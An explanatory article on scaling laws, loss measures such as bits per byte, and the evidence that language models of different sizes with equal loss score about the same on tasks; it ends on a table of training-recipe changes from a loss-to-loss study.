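# Comparing the capabilities of language models of different size at equal loss

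## Loss, scaling laws and four ways to compare models of different size

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every item that could come next. Developers train it on large amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives a higher probability to the item that actually came next. A model's size is its number of parameters, which ranges from a few million in small experiments to hundreds of billions or more in commercial systems.

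Larger models usually predict text better and do better at tasks such as answering exam questions or writing code. Simply comparing a large model with a small one therefore cannot show whether size helps with tasks only by improving prediction or also in some other way. Researchers can try to separate these effects by comparing models of different sizes that predict text equally well. They use the same idea to measure progress in training methods, comparing how much computation an old and a new method need to reach the same level of prediction.

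### Tokens, parameters and compute

Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from its fixed vocabulary. *The Life of a Token* (2026) uses a rule of thumb of about four bytes per token for English, where an ordinary character takes up one byte.

Three quantities describe a training run: the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the compute C, meaning the total count of arithmetic operations (FLOP). They are tied together by an approximation:

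C ≈ 6ND

The six in 6ND is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, or four more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations in detail for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and got totals of 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND. By the 6ND formula, training a 1-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

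Developers also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, partway through training. Each checkpoint has the same N as the finished model but a smaller D, so a single run yields a series of models that get better at predicting text.

### From loss to bits per byte

The standard measure of prediction is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

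where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave probability 1 to every correct token would have a loss of zero. One that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. The unit is the nat, which is what natural logarithms produce. Training loss is the loss on the text the model is learning from, and validation loss is the loss on text held out from training. When a model sees each passage only once the two nearly coincide, which is why Hoffmann and colleagues could use a smoothed training loss as a stand-in for loss on unseen text.

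Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A loss of 2.00 nats is a perplexity of 7.39, meaning that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among about seven equally likely tokens. Perplexity ranks models in the same order as loss.

Neither number travels well between tokenizers. A tokenizer with long tokens asks the model to predict more text at each step, so the loss per token goes up even if the model is no worse at predicting the text. The usual remedy rests on an observation that *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) puts plainly: a text holds the same amount of information however one segments it. So one takes the total loss, converts it from nats to bits, and divides by the number of bytes:

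bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × L ÷ ln 2

*The Pile* (2021) introduced a large collection of text for training and testing, and reports that the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produces 0.29335 tokens per byte of it. A loss of 2.00 nats per token is 2.00 ÷ 0.6931 = 2.885 bits per token, which on this text is 2.885 × 0.29335 = 0.846 bits per byte.

The same loss per token can mean very different things with different tokenizers. In *Parameter Golf* (2026), a study of very small models, a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens gave about 2.4 bytes per token and a vocabulary of 8,192 gave about 3.7. A loss of 2.00 nats per token would be 1.20 bits per byte with the smaller vocabulary and 0.78 with the larger, so two models with the same loss per token could differ greatly in quality.

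Bits per byte is not perfectly neutral either. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) calculated the scores of models that have learned nothing and spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. These scores vary with the tokenizer. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 gives the best score, and two published tokenizers with the same vocabulary size of 200,000 differ by 0.88 bits per byte. This doesn't make the unit wrong, since two models that make the same predictions about a text still get the same score, as Schaeffer and Koyejo point out. But the score depends on both the model and its tokenizer, so the cleanest comparisons of size use one tokenizer throughout.

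### The scaling law

In 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that loss falls as a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted the formula that most later work has used:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

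E is the irreducible loss, the value that L approaches as parameters and data both grow without limit. It is above zero because even an ideal predictor could not predict text perfectly. The size term, A/N^α, is the loss added by having only N parameters, however long the model is trained. The data term, B/D^β, is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The sum of these two terms, L − E, is the reducible loss, the only part that scaling can reduce.

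The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with loss in nats per token. They apply to one collection of text and one tokenizer, so a loss of 2.2 from this formula is not comparable to a loss of 2.2 measured on other text or with another tokenizer.

Because two penalties add up to one total, a model can reach the same loss in many ways. Fix a target loss L*, and any N large enough that its size term stays below L* − E has exactly one matching number of tokens:

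D = (B ÷ (L* − E − A/N^α))^(1/β)

N can vary continuously, so infinitely many pairs (N, D) lie on the same curve. The table shows pairs from the curve where the loss is 2.22, the value calculated from the published constants for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens.

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14 trillion | 28,000 | 4.3 × 10²² |
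| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 1,000 | 6.0 × 10²¹ |
| 3.1 billion | 174 billion | 56 | 3.2 × 10²¹ |
| 7 billion | 91 billion | 13 | 3.8 × 10²¹ |
| 70 billion | 37 billion | 0.5 | 1.6 × 10²² |

Compute is lowest in the middle, at 3.1 billion parameters, and rises steeply towards both ends. Below about 300 million parameters, the size term alone exceeds the whole reducible loss, so no amount of data can bring the model to the target loss. The 70-billion row may be unreliable because it has only 0.5 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the original runs and found that the formula fit poorly for five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter.

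### A worked example, and a factor of two

With the published constants, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 91 billion tokens to match the loss of the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion, or about an eleventh as many. The small model's size term is 406.4 ÷ (10⁹)^0.34 = 0.354 and its data term is 410.7 ÷ (10¹²)^0.28 = 0.179, so its reducible loss is 0.533. The larger model's size term is 0.183, so its data term must be 0.351 for the two losses to be equal. Solving 410.7 ÷ D^0.28 = 0.351 gives D ≈ 91 billion.

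However, the answer depends heavily on which estimates of the constants are used. Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research institute Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the original data points from a figure in the 2022 paper and refitted the same formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With those constants, the 7-billion-parameter model needs about 47 billion tokens, roughly half as many as with the original constants.

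| Constants | E | Size term, 1B | Data term, 1T tokens | Loss to match | Size term, 7B | Tokens the 7B model needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as printed | 1.690 | 0.354 | 0.179 | 2.223 | 0.183 | 91 billion |
| 2022, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.360 | 0.157 | 2.210 | 0.186 | 73 billion |
| 2024 refit | 1.817 | 0.357 | 0.085 | 2.259 | 0.182 | 47 billion |
| 2023 fit, other text | 1.869 | 0.349 | 0.087 | 2.305 | 0.176 | 45 billion |

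Part of the gap comes from rounding. Besiroglu and colleagues found more exact constants in comments in the 2022 paper's source file, where β is 0.2849 rather than 0.28. That correction alone changes the answer from 91 to 73 billion. The rest of the gap arose because the 2022 fitting routine stopped too early. It averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, as the original team has confirmed. The last row uses constants from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which were fitted to a different body of web text with α and β forced to be equal. Its agreement with the refit is encouraging, but it is not a replication, because both the text and the form of the fit are different.

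In every row of the table, going from 1 to 7 billion parameters lowers the loss by between 0.171 and 0.176 nats. The fits differ more on how much a small model could still gain from more data after a trillion tokens, and the printed constants give twice the refit's figure. The 2022 experiments covered runs of 5 to 500 billion tokens, so all of these estimates of the remaining gain are extrapolations.

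Using a scaling law to estimate token counts from loss turns small errors in loss into large errors in tokens, because loss falls so slowly late in training. The predicted losses, 2.22 and 2.26, are within 2% of each other, but the token counts differ by a factor of two. Under the refit, an error of 0.01 nats corresponds to about 10% of the tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 30% for the small model at a trillion tokens.

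Better fitting will not remove this problem entirely. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs, fitted the usual formula by the usual procedure, and then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. When extended to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most and least optimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for a given loss. Some of that spread came from imperfect searching, since the standard procedure had missed the best attainable fit by 2% to 180%. But on synthetic data, two fits provably within 1% of the best still differed by a factor of 75. The example here extrapolates much less far beyond its data, and its factor of two is small by comparison. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the formula's predictions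 got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted runs widened.

The recommended ratio of tokens to parameters is more robust. If training compute is the only concern, the refit recommends about 20 tokens per parameter at the scale of the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, which agrees with their other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) identifies three ways to count the original models' parameters, which differ by up to 15.2%, and shows that the choice has little effect on the fitted constants or the ratio of 20. The quality of the underlying runs matters more. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They could see no scaling law when they tried only 4 training configurations per size, and needed 256 to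 get an accurate one.

So 47 billion is the better estimate, but it is only precise enough to support a claim of roughly "some tens of billions". A scaling law is useful for planning which models to train, but to claim that two models have equal loss, one should measure the loss of both on the same text.

### Four designs

For a given N and training recipe, fixing any one of D, C and L determines the other two. A comparison across sizes can therefore hold one of these three equal while the other two vary. A fourth design holds N equal and so compares models of the same size. For each design, the table uses the same baseline, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, which takes 6.0 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and has a loss of 2.26 under the refitted constants.

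| Held equal | Model set against it | Its loss | Its compute (FLOP) | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1B on 47 billion tokens | 2.44 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | What does more training buy at a given size? |
| Tokens | 7B on 1 trillion tokens | 2.08 | 4.2 × 10²² | What does size buy from the same amount of text? |
| Compute | 7B on 143 billion tokens | 2.17 | 6.0 × 10²¹ | Which size makes the best use of a training budget? |
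| Loss | 7B on 47 billion tokens | 2.26 | 2.0 × 10²¹ | Does size matter beyond the loss it buys? |

Comparing models with equal parameter counts suits researchers whose hardware limits model size. It also suits tests of a new architecture or a new selection of training text, where a difference in size would confound the results.

For some years, researchers trained models of different sizes on the same number of tokens, more out of habit than by deliberate choice. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, Jurassic-1 with 178 billion and Gopher with 280 billion were all trained on about 300 billion tokens. Comparing models at equal tokens shows what Kaplan and colleagues called sample efficiency, the ability of larger models to learn more from the same text. However, it favors the larger model, because training a model with seven times the parameters on the same number of tokens takes seven times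 the compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared models trained with equal compute. They chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, trained models of many sizes within each, and found that loss was always lowest at an intermediate size. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. It also had a lower loss on every part of The Pile, so the result cannot show whether anything besides loss contributed to the higher score.

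Running a model also takes compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing loss with a fixed amount of training compute, and that developers deliberately train small models far past that point because they take less compute to run. The 1-billion-parameter model in the example is one of these. It takes three times the training compute of the 7-billion-parameter model with the same loss, but about a seventh as much compute for each token it later reads or writes. After roughly 340 billion tokens of use, these savings offset the extra training compute.

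Equal loss is the only one of the four designs that removes the larger model's advantage in prediction. If the two models still score differently on tasks, loss doesn't capture everything that affects their scores. If they score alike, the larger model's usual lead comes from its lower loss. The design also shows how much compute each model needs to reach the same loss, and the ratio of the old method's compute to the new method's is called the compute-equivalent gain. Researchers don't have to train a model to an exact target loss, because they can choose from many checkpoints. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,000 of them. However, training normally ends with a gradual lowering of the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and a checkpoint may come from before that point. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model stopped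 that early has a higher loss than one whose schedule was planned for the shorter run.

Models of different size with equal loss can differ greatly in how much text they were trained on. In the example, the larger model was trained on 47 billion tokens and the smaller one on a trillion, about twenty times as many. If their task scores differ, the cause may be the larger model's extra parameters or its smaller amount of training text, and an experimenter cannot determine which from the matched loss.

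## Do models of different size with equal loss score the same?

On the tasks that researchers have tested, models of different size with equal loss score about the same. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) found this for checkpoints of OPT, Meta's family of models with up to 175 billion parameters. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found it for models trained for the study and tested in two languages. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found it for much smaller models. In each paper's plots of task score against loss, the points for different sizes fall on roughly one curve. This is good evidence that size has little effect on these tasks beyond its effect on loss, although a score difference of one or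 two percentage points can be hard to see on a plot.

### The claim

Consider a family of models that share an architecture, a tokenizer, a source of training text and a training method, and differ only in their parameters N and training tokens D. A model's score S on a task could depend on both its loss and its size:

S = g(L, N)

The number of tokens needs no place of its own in this formula, because L and N together determine it. The equal-loss claim is that N drops out as well:

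S = f(L)

Each task has its own curve f, which can have any shape, but models of every size lie on it.

The claim is only about size. *Nexus* (2026) and *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) both report that, among models of the same size, changing the training method can alter task performance while barely changing the loss. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) compares models that read single bytes with models that read tokens, and describes a case where the token model predicts text worse, in bits per byte, but does better on tasks. A fair test of size therefore has to keep the training method, architecture and tokenizer the same.

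### Why equal loss might mean equal scores

Du and colleagues start from how a model answers a question. The probability that it gives to the correct answer y after a question x is

p(y | x) = exp(−ℓ(y | x))

where ℓ is the model's total loss on the tokens of the answer. A task score depends on ℓ for particular answers, whereas L is an average over a whole body of text. L can determine the score only if it is a reliable guide to ℓ, and there are several ways in which it might not be.

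Two models with equal loss can score differently because loss is an average, which can hide differences in what they have learned. Suppose one model has a loss of 2 nats on every token, and another has 1 nat on half of the tokens and 3 nats on the rest. Both average 2 nats. But if a task needs a one-token answer of the kind that the second model predicts well, the first model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.14 and the second gives it 0.37. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) raises this objection to forecasting task scores from average loss, and proposes a method that uses a model's probabilities for 256,000 individual tokens instead.

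Such mismatches would be rare if models of all sizes learned the same things in the same order, because each level of loss would then correspond to one stage of learning. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examines 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters for common stages. Early in training, a model's predictions resembled the overall frequency of each word. Later they resembled the frequency of a word given the one before it, then given the two before it, and so on through sequences of up to five words. The pattern was the same at every size and in three different architectures. Larger models moved further away from predictions based on short sequences, which suggests that they learn additional relations that small models never learn. That is compatible with the equal-loss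 claim, since the larger models also reach lower losses.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models learn skills in the same order. They gave 91 simple tasks to checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The tasks included copying a word, naming a country's capital, and writing a verb's "-ing" form in capital letters. The rank correlation between two models' orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. The models learned copying first and multistep arithmetic late.

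The models no longer acquired skills in the same order when Liu and colleagues instead measured the point at which each model reached some fraction of its own best score. This matters less here, because an equal-loss comparison concerns absolute scores. The larger gap in the argument is that two models could acquire the same skills in the same order but at different losses. Liu and colleagues timed the skills by training tokens, not by loss.

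The text used to measure loss must also draw on the abilities the tasks require. A model might get much better at law or arithmetic with hardly any change in its average loss on web pages. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on an 80-billion-parameter model, found that the choice of text can also change which training settings look best. It used small training runs to predict the learning rate that would give the full model the lowest loss. The prediction was 0.00051 when loss was measured on held-out documents from the training collection, and 0.00082 ± 0.00021 when it was measured on revised validation texts. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a model's loss on questions unlike anything in the training text may depend on its size as well as on its average loss.

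None of these conditions holds perfectly, but the equal-loss claim could still be accurate enough to be useful. Only experiments can show how accurate it is.

### What holding loss equal removes

Adding parameters while keeping the training tokens fixed changes a model's score by two routes:

dS/dN = (∂g/∂L)(∂L/∂N) + ∂g/∂N

The product on the left is the indirect effect, in which more parameters lower the loss and the lower loss raises the score. The remaining term is the direct effect of more parameters on the score when the loss stays the same. An equal-loss comparison removes the indirect effect and measures the direct one.

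When people say that larger models are better, they probably have mostly the indirect effect in mind. In the worked example with the refitted constants, going from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters at a trillion tokens lowers the loss from 2.26 to 2.08. If the equal-loss claim is right, the larger model's whole advantage on tasks comes from those 0.18 nats, and a 1-billion-parameter model with a loss of 2.08 would score just as well. But under those constants, the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model never falls below 2.17, however much text it is trained on. A model may therefore need to be larger to reach a given score, even if size has no direct effect on scores.

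Two models with equal loss can still differ in how much they cost to train and run, as the worked example showed. A developer could therefore have reason to prefer one of them even if they scored the same.

A finding of no difference can also have more than one explanation. Comparing models at equal loss measures only the combined effect of model size and amount of training text. On a particular task, the larger model's extra parameters might help while its smaller amount of training text hurts by the same amount.

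### What the studies cover

| Study | Parameters | Training tokens | Tasks | Text for measuring loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | 125 million to 175 billion | Up to 300 billion | 74 multiple-choice tasks | Held-out text |
| Du and colleagues | 300 million to 32 billion | 33 billion to 3 trillion | 12 datasets in English and Chinese | Training text |
| Qin and colleagues | 14 million to 600 million | 30 million to 30 billion new tokens, plus up to 120 billion repeated or paraphrased | Five tasks scored by accuracy, others by loss on the correct answer | Held-out text |

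### The OPT checkpoints

The OPT models suit this test because all sizes use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, of which 180 billion were unique. Xia and colleagues obtained 147 checkpoints across six sizes. Before looking at tasks, they examined whether models of different size predict the same individual tokens equally well. They tracked how each model's perplexity on each of about 102,000 tokens from books changed during training. They then used a fitted trend line to sort the tokens into those a model had finished learning, those it was still learning, and those it was getting worse at. About 60% of tokens fell into one of these three groups.

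Tokens that the 1.3-billion-parameter model had finished learning after a tenth of its training had also stopped improving in the larger models. These were mostly prepositions, determiners and punctuation. The small models, however, were still improving on many tokens that the 175-billion-parameter model had finished learning. On some tokens, the 1.3-billion-parameter model got steadily worse, while the larger models first got worse and then recovered.

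When Xia and colleagues plotted these trajectories against validation perplexity, the curves for different sizes largely overlapped. This is more direct evidence for the equal-loss claim than models learning skills in the same order, because it compares the models at equal loss. The one clear exception was the tokens that the 1.3-billion-parameter model got worse at, where its curve separated from those of the larger models.

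The task scores came from 74 multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests. Each prompt contained two solved examples, and the model's answer was the option with the highest length-adjusted probability. When average accuracy was plotted against validation perplexity, the results for the different model sizes again overlapped heavily.

When Xia and colleagues compared the same checkpoints at equal training compute instead of equal loss, smaller models scored higher than larger ones, except for the smallest, with 125 million parameters. At equal training tokens, larger models scored higher. So the choice of what to hold equal can by itself make small models look better, large models look better, or size appear not to matter.

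The models range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, but the small ones never reach the losses at which the large ones spend most of their training. Models at opposite ends of the range can therefore be compared at equal loss only near the start of the larger one's training, when it still does poorly on hard tasks. By the refitted scaling law, the 175-billion-parameter model would match the final loss of the 1.3-billion-parameter model after about 15 billion tokens, or 5% of the larger model's training. This estimate is rough because the formula is unreliable with so few tokens per parameter. Models closer in size, such as those with 13 and 30 billion parameters, overlap in loss for much longer.

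Xia and colleagues also searched for text that models with equal loss predict differently. They generated passages by choosing words to which the 125-million-parameter model gave a higher probability than the 30-billion-parameter model did. The passages were grammatical but strange, and one began "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great". On these passages, models of different size had different perplexities even when their validation perplexities were equal. Xia and colleagues concluded that the predictions of such models are similar but not identical. Because they designed the passages to bring out differences, the result does not show how often such differences would occur in ordinary text.

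The task results are also limited, because multiple-choice questions scored by probability resemble the prediction task the models trained on, and an average over 74 tasks can hide differences on individual tasks. Scores on individual tasks fluctuated much more during training than the average did, but they still broadly followed validation perplexity across sizes.

### Twelve datasets and models of up to 32 billion parameters

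Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each, and a model with 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion. The text was four parts English to one part Chinese, and all models used the same tokenizer. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, recorded its training loss and tested it on 12 datasets without any further training for the tasks.

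The table gives the correlation between loss and score across the checkpoints of all three models. A rank correlation of −1 would mean a checkpoint with a lower loss always had a higher score, and a linear correlation of −1 would mean the points lay on a straight line.

| Dataset | What it tests | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | −0.996 | −0.994 |
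| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| RACE | Reading comprehension | −0.977 | −0.963 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | −0.978 | −0.988 |
| NLPCC-KBQA | Factual questions, Chinese | −0.984 | −0.982 |
| ClozeT | Choosing a plausible continuation, Chinese | −0.986 | −0.985 |
| C3 | Reading comprehension, Chinese | −0.988 | −0.993 |
| CLUEWSC | Working out what a pronoun refers to, Chinese | −0.947 | −0.972 |
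| MMLU | Exam questions | −0.804 | −0.903 |
| C-Eval | Exam questions, Chinese | −0.831 | −0.884 |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | −0.975 | −0.874 |
| GSM8K-Chinese | Math word problems, Chinese | −0.948 | −0.829 |

These correlations show that scores follow loss closely, but they are weak evidence about whether size matters at equal loss. They would also be close to −1 if each size had its own curve slightly above or below the others, because every model improves as it trains. The evidence on size comes from the plots, where Du and colleagues could not tell the three models' points apart without the colors. When they plotted the same scores against training compute, the points for different sizes separated on most tasks. They did not estimate how much size affects scores at equal loss or give a margin of error.

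A direct effect of a point or two could easily go unnoticed on the smaller datasets. CLUEWSC has 508 questions, so a single score near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. For MMLU, with 14,042 questions, the standard error is about 0.4 points. Small errors in matching the losses matter less but add to the noise. Among the 150-million-parameter models in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a loss difference of 0.05 corresponded to only 1 or 2 points of average accuracy, and scores on individual tasks varied a lot.

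Most of the checkpoints in this first experiment came from partway through a run, before the learning rate had finished falling. Du and colleagues therefore trained another 28 models from scratch, each with a learning-rate schedule set for its own number of tokens. These models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens, which gave many near-matches in loss between models of different size. For example, the refitted scaling law predicts that the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens has a loss between those of the 6-billion-parameter models trained on 33 and 67 billion. The final scores again fell largely on one curve per dataset, so unfinished schedules are unlikely to explain the original result.

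They also checked two families that other groups had trained. For Pythia, a set of models with public checkpoints, they measured the loss themselves and found that models of all sizes followed the same curve on each of six tasks. For LLaMA, Meta's models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, no intermediate checkpoints were available, so they read losses and scores off the graphs in the original paper. Most points followed one trend on six question-answering and commonsense tasks. The exception was the 65-billion-parameter model, which scored worse than smaller models with the same loss early in its training, at losses above 1.8.

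Du and colleagues suggest that Meta may have smoothed the curves in its graphs. Smoothing would distort the earliest points most, and the exception covers only the first 10% of the largest model's training tokens. But the exception could also be real. At that stage, the largest model had seen less text than the smaller models with equal loss, so it may have had less knowledge. It is impossible to tell which explanation is right without the checkpoints.

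### The threshold near a loss of 2.2

On eight of the twelve datasets, scores improved steadily from the beginning of training. On MMLU, C-Eval and both versions of GSM8K, all three large runs scored no better than guessing (about 25% on MMLU, which has four options per question) until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues attribute the delay to the difficulty of the questions, since RACE has a similar multiple-choice format but shows no delay.

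The value 2.2 belongs to their text and their tokenizer, and has no special meaning for other models. What bears on the equal-loss claim is that models of all three sizes began to improve at about the same loss. This offers an explanation for abilities that seem to appear only in large models. If every model in a comparison trains on the same number of tokens, loss depends on size alone, and only models above a certain size get below the threshold η. In the scaling law, that size is

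N = (A ÷ (η − E − B/D^β))^(1/α)

If, for example, the threshold were a loss of 2.2 on the text behind the refitted constants, models trained on 300 billion tokens would need more than about 2.8 billion parameters to do better than guessing. For models trained on a trillion tokens, 1.7 billion would be enough. The ability would seem to require a minimum size, but that size would depend on how long the models had trained. Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if it is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

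Critics had argued that sudden improvements of this kind can result from scoring each answer as either right or wrong. To test this, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two measures that change gradually. The first, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, showed the same threshold. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities for each question and the true values, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better.

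The Brier score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but Du and colleagues explain that it can improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without any knowledge of the subject, if a model becomes less confident in its guesses. A model that always gives the first of four options a probability of 1 scores 0 when it is right, a quarter of the time, and 2 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The models they tested did not get below 0.75 until the loss passed the 2.2 threshold. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore an unlikely cause of the threshold on these two datasets, though the wider dispute over emergence involves other tasks and measures.

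The threshold also leaves less evidence for the equal-loss claim. Models that are all guessing get the same score whatever their size, so equal scores at losses above 2.2 don't support the claim on these four datasets. All 28 of the smaller models still scored close to chance on them, so the evidence from exam questions and math problems comes entirely from the later checkpoints of three training runs.

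### Repeated and paraphrased text

Qin and colleagues studied what developers can do when they run out of new text. They trained models of seven sizes on Dolma 3, a public text collection. Some models trained on each passage once, some trained on the same passages repeatedly, and some trained on a mixture of the originals and paraphrases written by another language model. They then measured every model's loss, in bits per byte, on the same 5 million held-out documents.

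This is a harder test of the equal-loss claim than the earlier studies provide. Models with equal loss could differ in size, in the number of tokens they trained on, and in how much of that text was new. Yet when Qin and colleagues plotted average accuracy on five tasks against validation loss, all the models fell on a single curve. The tasks were LAMBADA, where a model supplies the last word of a passage, HellaSwag, the science questions of OpenBookQA, and two tests of reading comprehension, RACE and SQuAD. The runs also shared a curve on each task separately, so the average was not hiding opposite effects on different tasks. Qin and colleagues describe validation loss as a "sufficient statistic" for capability, meaning that once the loss is known, the details of training add no information about the score.

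The results don't fully support that description. The largest model had 600 million parameters, and models of this size do little better than guessing on harder tests such as GSM8K or HumanEval, a set of programming problems. For these tests, Qin and colleagues measured how well a model predicted the reference answer, again in bits per byte, and the runs shared a curve here too. But predicting a given answer is a form of text prediction, so it is more likely than writing a correct solution to follow validation loss.

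The evidence is therefore strongest for reading comprehension, common sense and factual recall. It is weaker for exam questions and mathematics, where it depends on the three large runs by Du and colleagues. None of the three studies tested whether models with equal loss write working programs equally often. All three tested models straight after training on general text, whereas developers usually train commercial models further, to follow instructions and solve problems, before releasing them.

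## What must match before two losses can be compared

Two models can have the same loss on one text and very different losses on another. Mayilvahanan and colleagues give an example with two models that each have 421 million parameters and were trained on about 8 billion tokens. Both use Mamba, an architecture that reads text by updating a running summary of what came before. One was trained on a version of The Pile without copyrighted works, and the other on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages. In the last four rows of the table, the loss is on the correct answers to a task's questions.

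| Text or task | Loss of the model trained on The Pile | Loss of the model trained on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.32 | 3.31 |
| C4 | 3.70 | 3.17 |
| The Pile | 2.75 | 4.13 |
| HellaSwag | 3.23 | 2.94 |
| PIQA (everyday physical problems) | 4.14 | 3.73 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 6.07 | 6.34 |
| MMLU | 4.51 | 5.04 |

The two models look equal on FineWeb-Edu, but the model trained on C4 predicts the answers to HellaSwag and PIQA better, and the one trained on the Pile predicts the answers to ARC-Easy and MMLU better. If the models had also differed in size, a reader could easily have mistaken these differences for effects of size.

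### The loss-to-loss law

A simple formula relates a model's losses on two texts, as Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, discovered. They trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six collections of text. Some collections were mostly web pages, and one was entirely computer code. For models trained on any one collection, they found a shifted power law:

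L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are one model's losses on texts x and y. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on this collection would reach on those texts with unlimited parameters and data. The constant K sets how steep the curve is, and κ sets its shape. If κ is 1, the curve is a straight line. If κ is above 1, successive equal reductions in L_x bring smaller and smaller reductions in L_y, and if κ is below 1, they bring larger and larger ones.

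The formula doesn't include the number of parameters or training tokens, so if it holds exactly, two models trained on text from the same collection with the same L_x also have the same L_y, whatever their sizes. This is the equal-loss claim with loss on a second text in place of a task score.

The constants depend on the training collection. For models trained on web pages, each further reduction in loss on web pages brought less improvement on code. The formula predicts that even a model with unlimited parameters and data can do much worse on a new kind of text than one trained on that text directly. On multiple-choice tasks, the curves often bent the other way, with κ below 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that such tasks resemble rare parts of the training text, which models learn late or only when they are large.

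### Six changes to the training recipe

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used a single architecture and training method, so they could not tell which parts of the recipe determine the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed one part at a time, trained new models from scratch after each change, and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, with 200 to 800 per configuration, and measured loss on five collections of general text and on the correct answers to nine tasks. They trained Llama models, which are standard transformers, and Mamba models. They also included published models with up to 20 billion parameters.

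The last column of the table gives the area between the baseline's fitted curve and the curve after the change.

| What changed | Settings compared | Area between curves |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | FineWeb-Edu, C4, The Pile | 0.22 |
| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 | 0.01 |
| Architecture | Llama, GPT, Mamba | 0.02 |
| Model size | 59 million to 420 million parameters | 0.02 |
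| Context length | 1,024, 2,048 and 3,076 tokens | 0.02 |
| Optimization | Two learning-rate schedules, two learning rates, two strengths of weight decay | 0.02 |

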